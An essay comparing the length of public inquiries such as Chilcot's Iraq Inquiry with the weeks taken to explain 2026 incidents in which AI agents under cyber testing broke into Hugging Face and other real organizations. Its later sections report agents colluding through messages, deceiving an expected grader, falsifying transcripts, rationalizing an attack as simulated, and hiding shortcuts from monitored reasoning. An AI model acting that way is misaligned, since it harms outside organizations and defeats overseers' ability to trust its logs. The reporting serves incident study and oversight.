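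The argument against letting people respond to an inquiry's criticisms before publication is that they can delay the report and have the strongest reason to do so. MPs raised this with Chilcot several times in February 2015. He said he had no evidence that anyone was spinning out the process, and that he would allow a reasonable but not indefinite time for it. Most of the process was still to come, however. He also told them he could say nothing useful about a publication date until it was complete, and he did not give the prime minister a timetable until 28 October. Even if nobody was stalling, the report had to wait for the slowest reply he was willing to accept.

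Warning letters have delayed other inquiries too. According to the National Audit Office, the chairman of the inquiry into deaths and poor care at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire estimated that they added six months to his work. That was a statutory inquiry, and its rules required the letters. The Iraq Inquiry was not bound by those rules, but Chilcot thought it needed to send them anyway.

Lawyers who reviewed the practice for a parliamentary committee in 2016 concluded that the common law doesn't require it if people have already had ample opportunity to comment on the criticism. They thought it had become standard partly out of caution. Their conclusion would have been little help to Chilcot, because his witnesses testified before his inquiry knew what it would criticize. An inquiry that wants to drop the final round of letters would have to read the documents first and put its criticisms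 to people at the hearings.

The last stage, and the smallest of the delays, was a check of the finished text for anything that might damage national security. Cameron promised that it would take no longer than two weeks, the time officials had needed to check the report of the inquiry into the abuser Jimmy Savile. Two weeks would be only about a sixth of the twelve weeks between the planned completion of the text and its publication. Most of the rest presumably went on preparing the enormous report and its documents for publication.

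MPs later investigated the delays. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot Inquiry* (2017) discusses scope, sensitive documents, right of reply and resources. The government took nine months to respond, and its response disappointed the committee. In 2018 the National Audit Office found that the government had not kept earlier promises to update its guidance for inquiries and review the rules on right of reply.

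### What Hutton and Butler had not covered

Sir Richard Ottaway, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed out to Chilcot that four inquiries before the Iraq Inquiry had looked at the case for the war and that none had taken more than six months.

Two of these were government inquiries with narrow remits. The Hutton Inquiry (2004) investigated the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert who had been named as the likely source of a BBC report that the government had exaggerated the threat from Iraq. Later in 2004, a committee under Lord Butler reported on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Butler's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD*, an edited version of the committee's report, begins with a chapter on how governments gather and use intelligence. Chilcot, who had served on the committee, recalled that it had come across questions it could not pursue because they were outside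 its terms of reference.

The Iraq Inquiry's most important finding was that diplomatic options had not been exhausted in March 2003, and that military action was therefore not a last resort. To reach it, the committee had to compare what weapons inspectors were reporting with what the US government was prepared to accept and what Blair had told Bush. An inquiry into the intelligence alone could have found every error in it without establishing whether Britain had an alternative to war.

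Blair's notes to Bush provided some of the most striking evidence. The Sunday Post's *Letters to George Bush from Tony Blair pledged support for Iraq action* reports that on 28 July 2002, eight months before the invasion, Blair assured Bush that he would be with him "whatever". The Intercept's *Chilcot Report* (2016) argues that the note confirmed what the "Downing Street memo", a leaked record of a meeting that same month, had shown in 2005. The note is better evidence of what Blair had promised, because it was his own commitment to the president, while the memo was an official's record of a discussion.

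The Iraq Inquiry (2016) gave no opinion on whether the war was legal, but its executive summary described the way the government had decided that there was a legal basis as "far from satisfactory". Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, had advised on 7 March 2003 that a further UN resolution would be the safest course. Within a week he had concluded that the war would be lawful without one. Ministers met on 17 March without seeing written advice that set out the arguments on both sides.

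The government had already released the 7 March advice in 2005 after a leak. The inquiry's contribution was to connect the advice to the Cabinet's records. The record of the 17 March meeting is one of the five that it published in full, so readers can see what ministers discussed.

Hutton and Butler reported before most of the events that followed the invasion, so they could not have made the findings about that period. Foster writes that departments planning for the aftermath failed to share vital advice and that the Cabinet was often sidelined.

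The extra years did not make the inquiry's account complete, because it neither asked for nor received access to American archives. Committee members held talks in Washington, but Chilcot said these were not evidence. The report therefore explains why Britain joined the invasion much better than why the United States launched it. A diplomatic historian who introduced a scholarly discussion of the report for ISSF, a forum on international security, wrote that few sensational details had emerged and that most observers thought the report confirmed what they already believed. Blair accepted full responsibility for the decision to join the invasion in the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016).

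A parliamentary committee had recommended dividing the inquiry into two parts, which might have let Chilcot's committee publish its findings on the decision for war earlier. The committee considered this but decided against it. Chilcot said they could not judge the planning before the invasion without examining what happened afterwards, and that an interim report would have meant going through the right of reply twice.

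The first reason is convincing for the planning but weaker for the legal advice and the diplomacy, because the decisions on those were over by 20 March 2003. The second is a real drawback, though fewer people would have been involved each time. An early report on the decision for war would still have had to wait for the government to agree to publish the Cabinet minutes and Blair's notes, which it needed. But it might have appeared a year or two before 2016. While the inquiry was under way, Britain intervened in Libya in 2011 and the House of Commons debated military action in Syria in 2013.

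## Incidents caused by AI agents: how quickly they have been explained

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their AI systems had entered other organizations' computers without permission. They published their main accounts between one and about five weeks later. By comparison, the Iraq Inquiry took seven years to explain decisions made by a fairly small group of ministers and officials.

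Both cases involved AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that work through a task by themselves. An agent takes a step, such as running a command, reads the result and then chooses the next step. These agents were taking hacking tests, which developers use to find out how dangerous a model could be.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private data. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. As with the flash crash, the event ended before anyone could explain it.

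OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July and later a much longer technical report, the source of most of the dates below.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Relative to the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 60 days before |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and forbidden internet access | About 46 days before |
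| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking test, which they allow to continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage | 6 days before |
| 11 July | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes the first account | 5 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | 10 days after |
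| 26 August | Outside investigators publish their report | 46 days after |

Hugging Face knew what had happened before it knew who was responsible. It reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, quotes its statement that the language model was "still not known". The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

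On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into the company's own research network. The files the staff preserved included login details for Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these logins, and that its investigators had found one of OpenAI's systems in their records. Each company had part of the evidence, as the two market regulators had after the flash crash.

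OpenAI had several earlier chances to find out what its agents were doing. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a hacking test in which agents were leaving each other messages, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service. They shut down and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered.

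The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that staff did not notice the agents' collusion for weeks. According to OpenAI, one team did notice about two weeks after the first message, but the people who later had to respond did not know what it meant. NASA had a similar problem during Columbia's last flight, when engineers were worried about the foam but managers did not act.

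OpenAI explained the human side of the incident least. Its technical report dates the agents' actions to the minute but covers the 27 June decision in one sentence, without reasons. It also doesn't explain why the team's observation in May went no further. The company said it was still reviewing its response to the early signs.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour while its own investigation was under way. Two people from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is their account.

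The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the improvised message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, and each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR concluded that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 120,000 words a day, 220 days a year, would need more than 70 years to read them all.

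METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The three investigators checked what they could but had to trust much of the rest.

METR reported several problems with the analysis done by its AI agents. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two data sets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have made its conduct look better than it was. METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. It still judged that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI help.

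The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission struggled to read everything that Goldman Sachs sent them. METR used machines to read the material on this incident in days, but three people could not properly check a thousand pages of analysis in that time. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones.

The records also had gaps. METR took a random sample of 100 messages, looked for the action behind each in the transcripts, and estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The Columbia investigators did not face this problem, because the shuttle's recorder could not alter its own tape.

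### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI first said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, and it kept that explanation in its technical report. METR concluded that the attack had grown out of an effort to learn how the test was scored, and that stealing answers was not the main aim.

According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. Their written reasoning showed that they didn't submit them because they expected a grader to read the transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

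The disagreement matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would not stop agents that already have them. METR's version fits the events better, since it explains why the agents kept going after they had the answers. But it depends on the AI-written summaries, and OpenAI's staff had access to more of the records.

According to both accounts, faulty test questions contributed to the incident. OpenAI reported that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. It also searched the main model's training records and found that cheating had increased as training went on, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded it. OpenAI thinks this made the later behaviour more likely, but METR's investigation did not check that claim because its agreed scope excluded training.

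In principle, investigators can test an AI model in ways they can't test a person. They can give it the same task again with one detail changed, for example by telling it that nobody will read its transcript. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and cut off access even for its own researchers. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented the closest equivalent to the Columbia investigators' test of firing foam at a spare wing panel.

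### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. The company notified the three affected organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed.

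The earliest incidents dated from April, so reconstruction took three to four months from the event and one week from the day Anthropic started to look. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything either. The evidence had been in the transcripts all along, much as Sarao's orders had been in the futures exchange's order book for years before anyone charged him.

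Anthropic had told its models that the test machines had no internet connection, but they did have one because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests. The models were looking for a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computers and ended up attacking real ones. Each of the three incidents involved a different model, and each model's written reasoning showed a different response to signs that the targets were real.

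Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

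Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend). The open connection supports this, but the Opus runs are evidence against it, because the model had the relevant fact and continued. Anthropic didn't explain how the misunderstanding with Irregular arose, and at that point it was still arranging for METR to review the transcripts.

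On 5 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed further similar incidents on a single day.

### Measuring how long it takes to explain a failure

Researchers have also studied ordinary failures, in which a team of agents gets a task wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts read each log and recorded which agent was responsible for the failure, at which step, and why.

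The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those by discussion. At the same rate, one person could explain 1,300 runs in about 15 weeks of full-time work.

Most real incidents would take much longer to explain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the typical length of these logs at about 10 steps for the automatically designed systems and 32.5 for the hand-built one. Zhang and colleagues left out most of the hand-built system's runs on one set of questions because the logs were too long to label.

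They then asked language models to do the same job. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs, and the models had to find and classify each one. The best model scored 11%.

Problems with the human labels may explain part of that low score. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that the TRAIL annotators had marked similar errors in different places and that some of their categories overlapped. For example, "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" could describe the same mistake.

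Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how much the quality of the log matters. The earlier logs showed what each agent had written but not the instructions and messages it had received. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the 184 failures could not be reliably explained from such logs. They built a new set of 220 failures with full records and compared results with and without the missing parts:

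| What the model had | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Better records helped a lot, especially in finding the step that went wrong. Rerunning the system added less. These scores come from outdated models, so current ones would probably do better.

Studies increasingly use AI models for the labelling as well. *ReCast* (2026) had three models each label 1,496 failed runs with the step that caused the failure. All three agreed on 766 runs, and two of the three agreed on another 346. The other 384, about a quarter, went to manual review. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a single model labelled 96 runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38.

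A newer collection, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failures, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Its creators made each one by inserting an error into a run, so they know the right answer. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because models now get nearly all of them right. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the collection contains cues that can give the answer away. Real incidents have no inserted error, and several mistakes may have contributed to them.

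### Why a complete log may still lack the reason

Some disagreements about what caused a failure remain even when the log is complete. Suppose a team of agents is planning a trip. One agent copies down the wrong departure time at step 3, and another, assigned to check the plan, approves it at step 6. Zhang and colleagues would blame step 3 because they look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Chen and colleagues would blame step 6 because the plan could still have been saved until then.

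Choosing between these answers requires deciding what the checker was supposed to do. The experts in the second study had agreed on rules for such decisions, but their first independent answers still differed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 for identifying the agent and 0.64 for identifying the step.

The reasons for an agent's actions are harder still to establish, because investigators usually take them from the reasoning that the model writes out before acting, and that reasoning may not be what led to the action. Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026.

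During one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and an investigator who searched the reasoning for admissions would have missed these.

Google gave this as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. According to METR, OpenAI also tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, which probably helped the Hugging Face investigators greatly. OpenAI found that the agents had written quite openly about their attempts to deceive the grader. If training had taught the agents to leave this out, the log would have contained the same actions with far less explanation, and the investigators might not have known what was missing.

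Anyone can read how Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself that the internet was a simulation, but the transcript doesn't show whether that belief caused the attack or whether the model was justifying something it would have done anyway. To find out, Anthropic would need to rerun the model many times with clearer evidence that the target was real, and its account doesn't report such an experiment.

### Notice within days, explanation later

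Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Most of these rules require notice that something happened, and few require an explanation.

| Rule | Deadline | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Notice |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Notice |
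| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible remedies |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases | Notice, then an investigation with no fixed end date |
| EU Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply | 2 to 15 days for a first report, 60 days after the incident is resolved for the last | Notice, then an analysis of the root cause |

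The two state laws require the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and a short, plain description. OpenAI could have supplied these within a day of connecting its agents with the break-in, since it published an account on 21 July. An explanation required within 72 hours would have been less reliable. OpenAI first described the main model as "pre-release", then explained a week later that it had never intended to release the model.

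The EU's Code of Practice is the only one of these rules with a deadline for explaining the cause, which is 60 days after the incident is resolved. METR's report appeared 37 days after OpenAI made the connection, so 60 days looks achievable even for a complicated incident. But a developer has some influence over when the incident is resolved, and so over when the 60 days start.

It isn't clear that either company's incident would fall under the state laws. Much of California's definition of a critical safety incident depends on death or injury. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer, but not during tests designed to provoke deception, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

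A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not have required a report of either incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only for a short list of events that happen outside structured testing. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced it on 23 July, but they had drafted it before either company disclosed anything.

METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation, like a British non-statutory inquiry, which cannot compel witnesses. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said it had noted any important removals. According to The Decoder, METR had called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents before it agreed to these terms.

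In October The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Since August the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself and to fine their providers. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers tests like these. If so, the Commission might not be able to use those powers.

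## What took the time in each case

The four inquiries took between five months and seven years to report, while the main accounts of the 2026 AI incidents came out within weeks. In the table, an inquiry starts on the day it was announced or activated, or the day its members were appointed. The AI incidents start on the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, or the day Anthropic began its review.

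| | Flash crash | Columbia | Financial crisis | Iraq | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event to start | Same day | Under 2 hours | 303 days from Lehman's bankruptcy | 2,279 days from the invasion | 9 days | About 3 months for the earliest incident |
| Start to report | 147 days | 206 days | 561 days | 2,578 days | 37 days | 7 days |
| Staff | Not published | Over 120, plus about 400 NASA engineers | Just over 50 | Under 20 in most years (estimated from spending) | 3 outside investigators; OpenAI's own not published | Not published |
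| Volume | 5.3 billion share-order records | Over 30,000 documents | Millions of pages | Over 150,000 documents | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files | 141,006 test runs |
| Powers | Regulators of many of the firms | NASA impounded evidence for it | Subpoena | No compulsion, but full access to government papers | None; relied on OpenAI's permission | Company reviewed its own records |
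| Cost | Not published | $50 million at first; final cost not published | Somewhat above $9.8 million | £13.1 million | About $400,000 of computing; wages not published | Not published |
| Later disputed? | Partly, over the weight of the sell order | Physical cause no; role of culture open to argument | Yes, by four of the ten members | Main findings not overturned | OpenAI and METR disagree about the motive | Outside review not yet done at publication |

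Anthropic's review took a week, the shortest time in the table, but the earliest incident it covered was already about three months old when the review began. METR's report on OpenAI's agents was quicker when counted from the event, at 46 days.

### Documents per person

The Columbia board's staff of about 120 handled 30,000 documents in seven months, or about 36 per person per month. Counting the 400 NASA engineers as staff lowers the figure to about 8. Many of these people were sorting debris or testing wing panels, so neither figure measures how fast people read.

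The calculation for the financial crisis has to use pages. "Millions" means at least two million, so 50 people working for 18 months would each have handled at least 2,200 pages a month, or about 440 documents at five pages each. The Iraq Inquiry's 150,000 documents, spread over 84 months and about 17 people, come to about 105 per person per month. The true Iraq figure is probably lower, because the team was larger in the first two years.

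METR's three investigators each had more than 400 transcripts to cover in about a month, but AI agents did most of the reading. There is no staff total for the flash crash inquiry, but even a hundred people working for all five months would each have had more than ten million records a month, so computers had to sort them.

These figures are a poor guide to efficiency. A small team with a large archive gets a high number whether it works quickly or is simply short of people. Documents per month of inquiry is a cruder measure but needs no guess about staff. The National Audit Office examined ten British inquiries in 2018 and had document counts for five:

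| Inquiry | Subject | Months | Documents | Documents per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid Staffordshire | Failures of care at a hospital trust | 31 | 64,319 | 2,070 |
| Iraq | Britain's part in the war | 84 | 150,000 | 1,790 |
| Morecambe Bay | Services at another hospital trust | 17 | 15,280 | 900 |
| Detainee | Possible British involvement in the mistreatment of prisoners held by other countries | 41 | 20,000 | 490 |
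| Baha Mousa | Death of an Iraqi held by British soldiers | 39 | 10,600 | 270 |

The Iraq Inquiry was the longest of the five, but it went through documents faster than any of the others except the Columbia board, which got through about 4,300 a month. The Baha Mousa inquiry was the slowest by this measure, partly because it relied more on testimony. It heard 388 witnesses, the most of the five.

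### Does a short event mean a short inquiry?

The flash crash staffs took 147 days to explain about half an hour of trading, a ratio of about 7,000 to 1. The Columbia board took 206 days to explain a 16-day flight, or 13 to 1. The Iraq Inquiry took seven years to cover eight years of events, so its ratio is below 1. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's ratio is about 0.8 if its subject was 2007 and 2008.

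This ratio would fall as events got longer even if every inquiry took one year, so the fall means little by itself. Comparing the growth in each duration is more useful. The eight years the Iraq Inquiry covered were about 140,000 times as long as the half hour of the flash crash, but the Iraq Inquiry took only about 18 times as long as the flash crash inquiry.

The ratio also depends on what counts as the event. OpenAI's agents spent two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face, and METR's report came 37 days after OpenAI made the connection, a ratio of 15 to 1. If the event started when the agents began leaving each other messages two months earlier, the ratio is about 0.6 to 1. The Columbia board likewise traced NASA's tolerance of foam loss back decades before the 16-day flight.

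Other British inquiries suggest that the length of an event is a poor guide to how long its inquiry will take. The Azelle Rodney Inquiry took 36 months to establish how one man had died on one day in April 2005, while the Leveson Inquiry took 16 months to examine the culture, practices and ethics of the whole British press.

However small the event, someone has to find investigators, obtain records, question people and write a report that the investigators can agree on. Even so, the shortest British inquiry since 1990, the Hammond Inquiry into ministerial conduct in the Hinduja affair, took 45 days, according to the Institute for Government. Anthropic took only a week, but it was searching its own logs and had no outside witnesses to question.

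The minimum time an inquiry needs seems to depend more on procedure and preparation than on the event. NASA cut the time for setting up to two hours by planning ahead. The Morecambe Bay team produced its report in 22 days, while the Iraq Inquiry took more than five years to produce its report. An inquiry that has to hold public hearings and then wait for replies needs much longer, at minimum, than a review by staff who already hold the records.

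### Where the months went

On average, the ten inquiries in the National Audit Office's sample spent 5% of their time setting up, 10% preparing for hearings, 40% holding them and 45% producing the report. The 26 British inquiries that had started and finished since 2005 took an average of 40 months. With the same shares, a 40-month inquiry would spend 2 months setting up, 4 preparing for hearings, 16 holding them and 18 producing the report.

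These figures leave out the wait before an inquiry begins. In the same ten cases, the time from the first incident to the announcement of the inquiry ranged from four to nine years and averaged about six and a half. The inquiries themselves averaged about three years. Iraq's six-year wait was therefore ordinary for Britain, while the American inquiries began unusually soon. Inquests, police investigations or courts martial often came before an inquiry, and all five inquiries that the National Audit Office studied in detail followed one of these.

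**Gathering records** took most of the time in the two shortest inquiries. The SEC's staff took about 100 of their 147 days to build a database of share orders and finish interviews. The Columbia investigators took 156 of their 206 days to reach the decisive foam test. Both teams also analysed evidence throughout these periods, so the figures are upper limits on the time spent collecting it.

**Gaining access** to material delayed the two inquiries that depended on institutions with something to lose. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission waited about five months for some of Goldman Sachs's material, though it could work on other subjects meanwhile. The dispute over Cabinet minutes and Blair's notes took about a year, or 14% of the Iraq Inquiry's length.

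**Hearings** took 18 months of the Iraq Inquiry, about a fifth of its total length and half the average share. The financial crisis commission held 19 days of public hearings. The Institute for Government reports almost 400 days of hearings for the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry and over 200 so far for Britain's Covid-19 inquiry. The Bichard Inquiry, which led to new criminal record checks, held 16 days of hearings and finished in eight months. Statutory inquiries in Britain must work in public, but the chair largely decides how many days of hearings to hold.

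**Right of reply** took up to 13 months, or 15%, of the Iraq Inquiry. The American timelines contain no comparable stage. The National Audit Office counts right of reply as part of producing the report, so its 45% figure for that work includes both writing and waiting for replies.

The Columbia board finished writing and published its report 50 days after the foam test, although it had begun drafting earlier. The Iraq Inquiry spent about 33 months reading, analysing and drafting, then almost three more on security checks and printing. The financial crisis commission's published dates don't separate writing from investigation.

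### British inquiries since 1990

Completed British inquiries since 1990 have taken just over three years on average, including one into deaths related to hyponatraemia (a low level of sodium in the blood) that took 13 years and three months. The Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) gives a higher average for more recent inquiries, nearly five years for statutory inquiries that had reported in the previous five years.

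The Institute for Government also finds that inquiries have been getting steadily longer. Its chart groups them by the year ministers announced them and leaves out those still running, so it probably understates the recent rise. It omits the Covid-19 inquiry, for example, which ministers announced in May 2021. That inquiry held its first public hearing in June 2023, and the institute does not expect its final report before 2027.

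Some of the rise may come from a shift towards statutory inquiries. Ministers announced two statutory and two non-statutory inquiries between 1990 and 1995, but 28 statutory and 5 non-statutory ones between 2016 and 2025. If non-statutory inquiries always took 20 months and statutory ones 40, in line with the two-to-one ratio of their average lengths, this shift alone would raise the overall average from 30 months to 37.

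Public inquiries have also become more common. Norris, in *The Hillsborough Law should be a starting point for reform*, counts 87 launched between 1990 and 2025, compared with 19 in the previous 30 years. The number under way or announced reached a record 27 in January 2026 and has since fallen to 22.

### Testing the explanations

The flash crash is the best evidence that the state of the records matters. The CFTC had one exchange's complete order book and finished weeks before the SEC, which had to merge four order books. The Iraq Inquiry took the longest even though its records were excellent. Good records help investigators establish what happened faster, but they save less time when most of the work is judging what people knew and agreeing how to describe it.

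Among the four inquiries, those with broader questions generally took longer. The flash crash staffs had to explain one afternoon, the Columbia board a flight and the program behind it, the financial crisis commission 22 subjects, and the Iraq Inquiry eight years of policy. The narrower British inquiries into the case for war also took no more than six months each. However, the Senate subcommittee that investigated the financial crisis took about 29 months on four questions, while the commission covered its 22 subjects in 18. The commission had a legal deadline, which probably made its inquiry shorter but less thorough.

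Power to compel witnesses doesn't explain the order. The financial crisis commission could issue subpoenas and finished in a quarter of the time taken by the Iraq Inquiry, which could not. But British statutory inquiries, which can compel witnesses, have been slower on average than non-statutory ones. In a small sample, a single case can reverse that pattern. Among the ten inquiries the National Audit Office examined, the six statutory ones averaged 33 months and the four non-statutory ones 40, but excluding Iraq lowers the non-statutory average to 25.

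Political stakes seem to cause the most delay before an inquiry starts and when it asks for sensitive papers. They delayed the start of the Iraq Inquiry and the release of Blair's notes. The loss of Columbia was also politically sensitive, but NASA's board started work the same day because the agency already had a plan. Rules written in advance can prevent some of this delay.

It is harder to test whether criticizing more people makes an inquiry longer, because Chilcot would not say how many people received his draft criticisms. The number of witnesses is a rough substitute. Across the eight of the National Audit Office's ten inquiries that have witness numbers, the correlation with length is 0.07, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The Iraq Inquiry heard 150 witnesses and was the longest in the sample. The Leveson Inquiry heard 337 and was one of the two shortest,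 though people involved in it still complained about how long the warning letters took.

However, the number of witnesses doesn't measure how many had reason to contest the findings. The flash crash staffs did not name the seller, and the Columbia board blamed no individual for the decisions it described, so in both cases fewer people had reputations to defend.

### Proposals to make British inquiries faster

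To shorten inquiries, a House of Lords committee recommended in 2024 that ministers consider giving each one an indicative deadline, which the chair would need permission to exceed, and requiring interim reports from those likely to be long. The government accepted both ideas in February 2025 but warned that nobody can estimate an inquiry's length accurately before it has gathered evidence and knows how many witnesses there will be. The Chilcot inquiry, for example, took much longer than the one year forecast.

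The Post Office inquiry was due to report in autumn 2022 but fell far behind because the government and other organizations were not ready to respond to it. The Institute for Government thinks deadlines are not enough on their own. It wants ministers to decide each inquiry's main purpose, such as changing policy or establishing in detail who did what, and then choose a form that suits it.

Its main model is New Zealand, which introduced three types of inquiry in 2013. Chairs there must justify a request for more time or money and get ministers' agreement. The ten "government inquiries", the simplest type, averaged 10 months. The one "public inquiry" took 18 months, and three of the four royal commissions averaged 20 months. The fourth, on the abuse of people in care, took seven years.

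Including that one, the average for all 15 is about 18 months, roughly half the British figure. Ministers probably use the simplest type for the simplest subjects, so the framework may not be the only reason for the shorter average. New Zealand's rules also do not prevent very long inquiries, as the seven-year commission shows.

The most important change under way is the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool football fans died. Police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters. Under the bill's duty of candour, public officials would have to be open and truthful with inquiries or risk criminal charges. The duty would also cover non-statutory inquiries that ministers set up, but it would not bind private companies or individuals outside government.

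Chairs could also ask public bodies for position statements setting out their view of the relevant events, so that the inquiry would learn early which facts were in dispute. The Institute for Government cites a review by UEFA, European football's governing body, of a Champions League disaster. Within a week of convening, the reviewers had asked about 30 organizations and people for such statements, with replies due in 14 days.

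The bill's duty of candour would not have settled the Iraq inquiry's longest dispute, because Chilcot's committee already had the documents and was waiting for permission to publish them. Position statements might have helped more, by raising some objections before the committee wrote its draft. Neither measure would help an inquiry with the American commission's problem, which was that a private bank delivered documents without an index.

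The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026 (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). Ministers had agreed that it would cover the intelligence services, with a secure process for sensitive information. The Lords debated it at second reading on 1 September (Alton, 2026, *The Hillsborough Bill*). At the end of October, a PoliticsHome opinion article, *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026), was still calling for closer examination.

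Administrative changes have come faster. Baroness Anderson told the Lords for the government in January 2026 that, since October 2025, a department that wants an inquiry has had to take a business case to a Cabinet Office minister before asking the prime minister. This may produce narrower questions, but it also adds a step before an inquiry can start. The promised handbook for people who run inquiries was still unpublished in late March. The Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee was taking evidence on how inquiries work as recently as 3 November.

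The Institute for Government also says that other bodies are testing AI to read evidence faster, a practice British inquiries had not adopted by December 2025. METR's experience suggests that AI could save inquiries a lot of reading time, but that they would need to set aside time to check the results.

### What four chosen cases cannot establish

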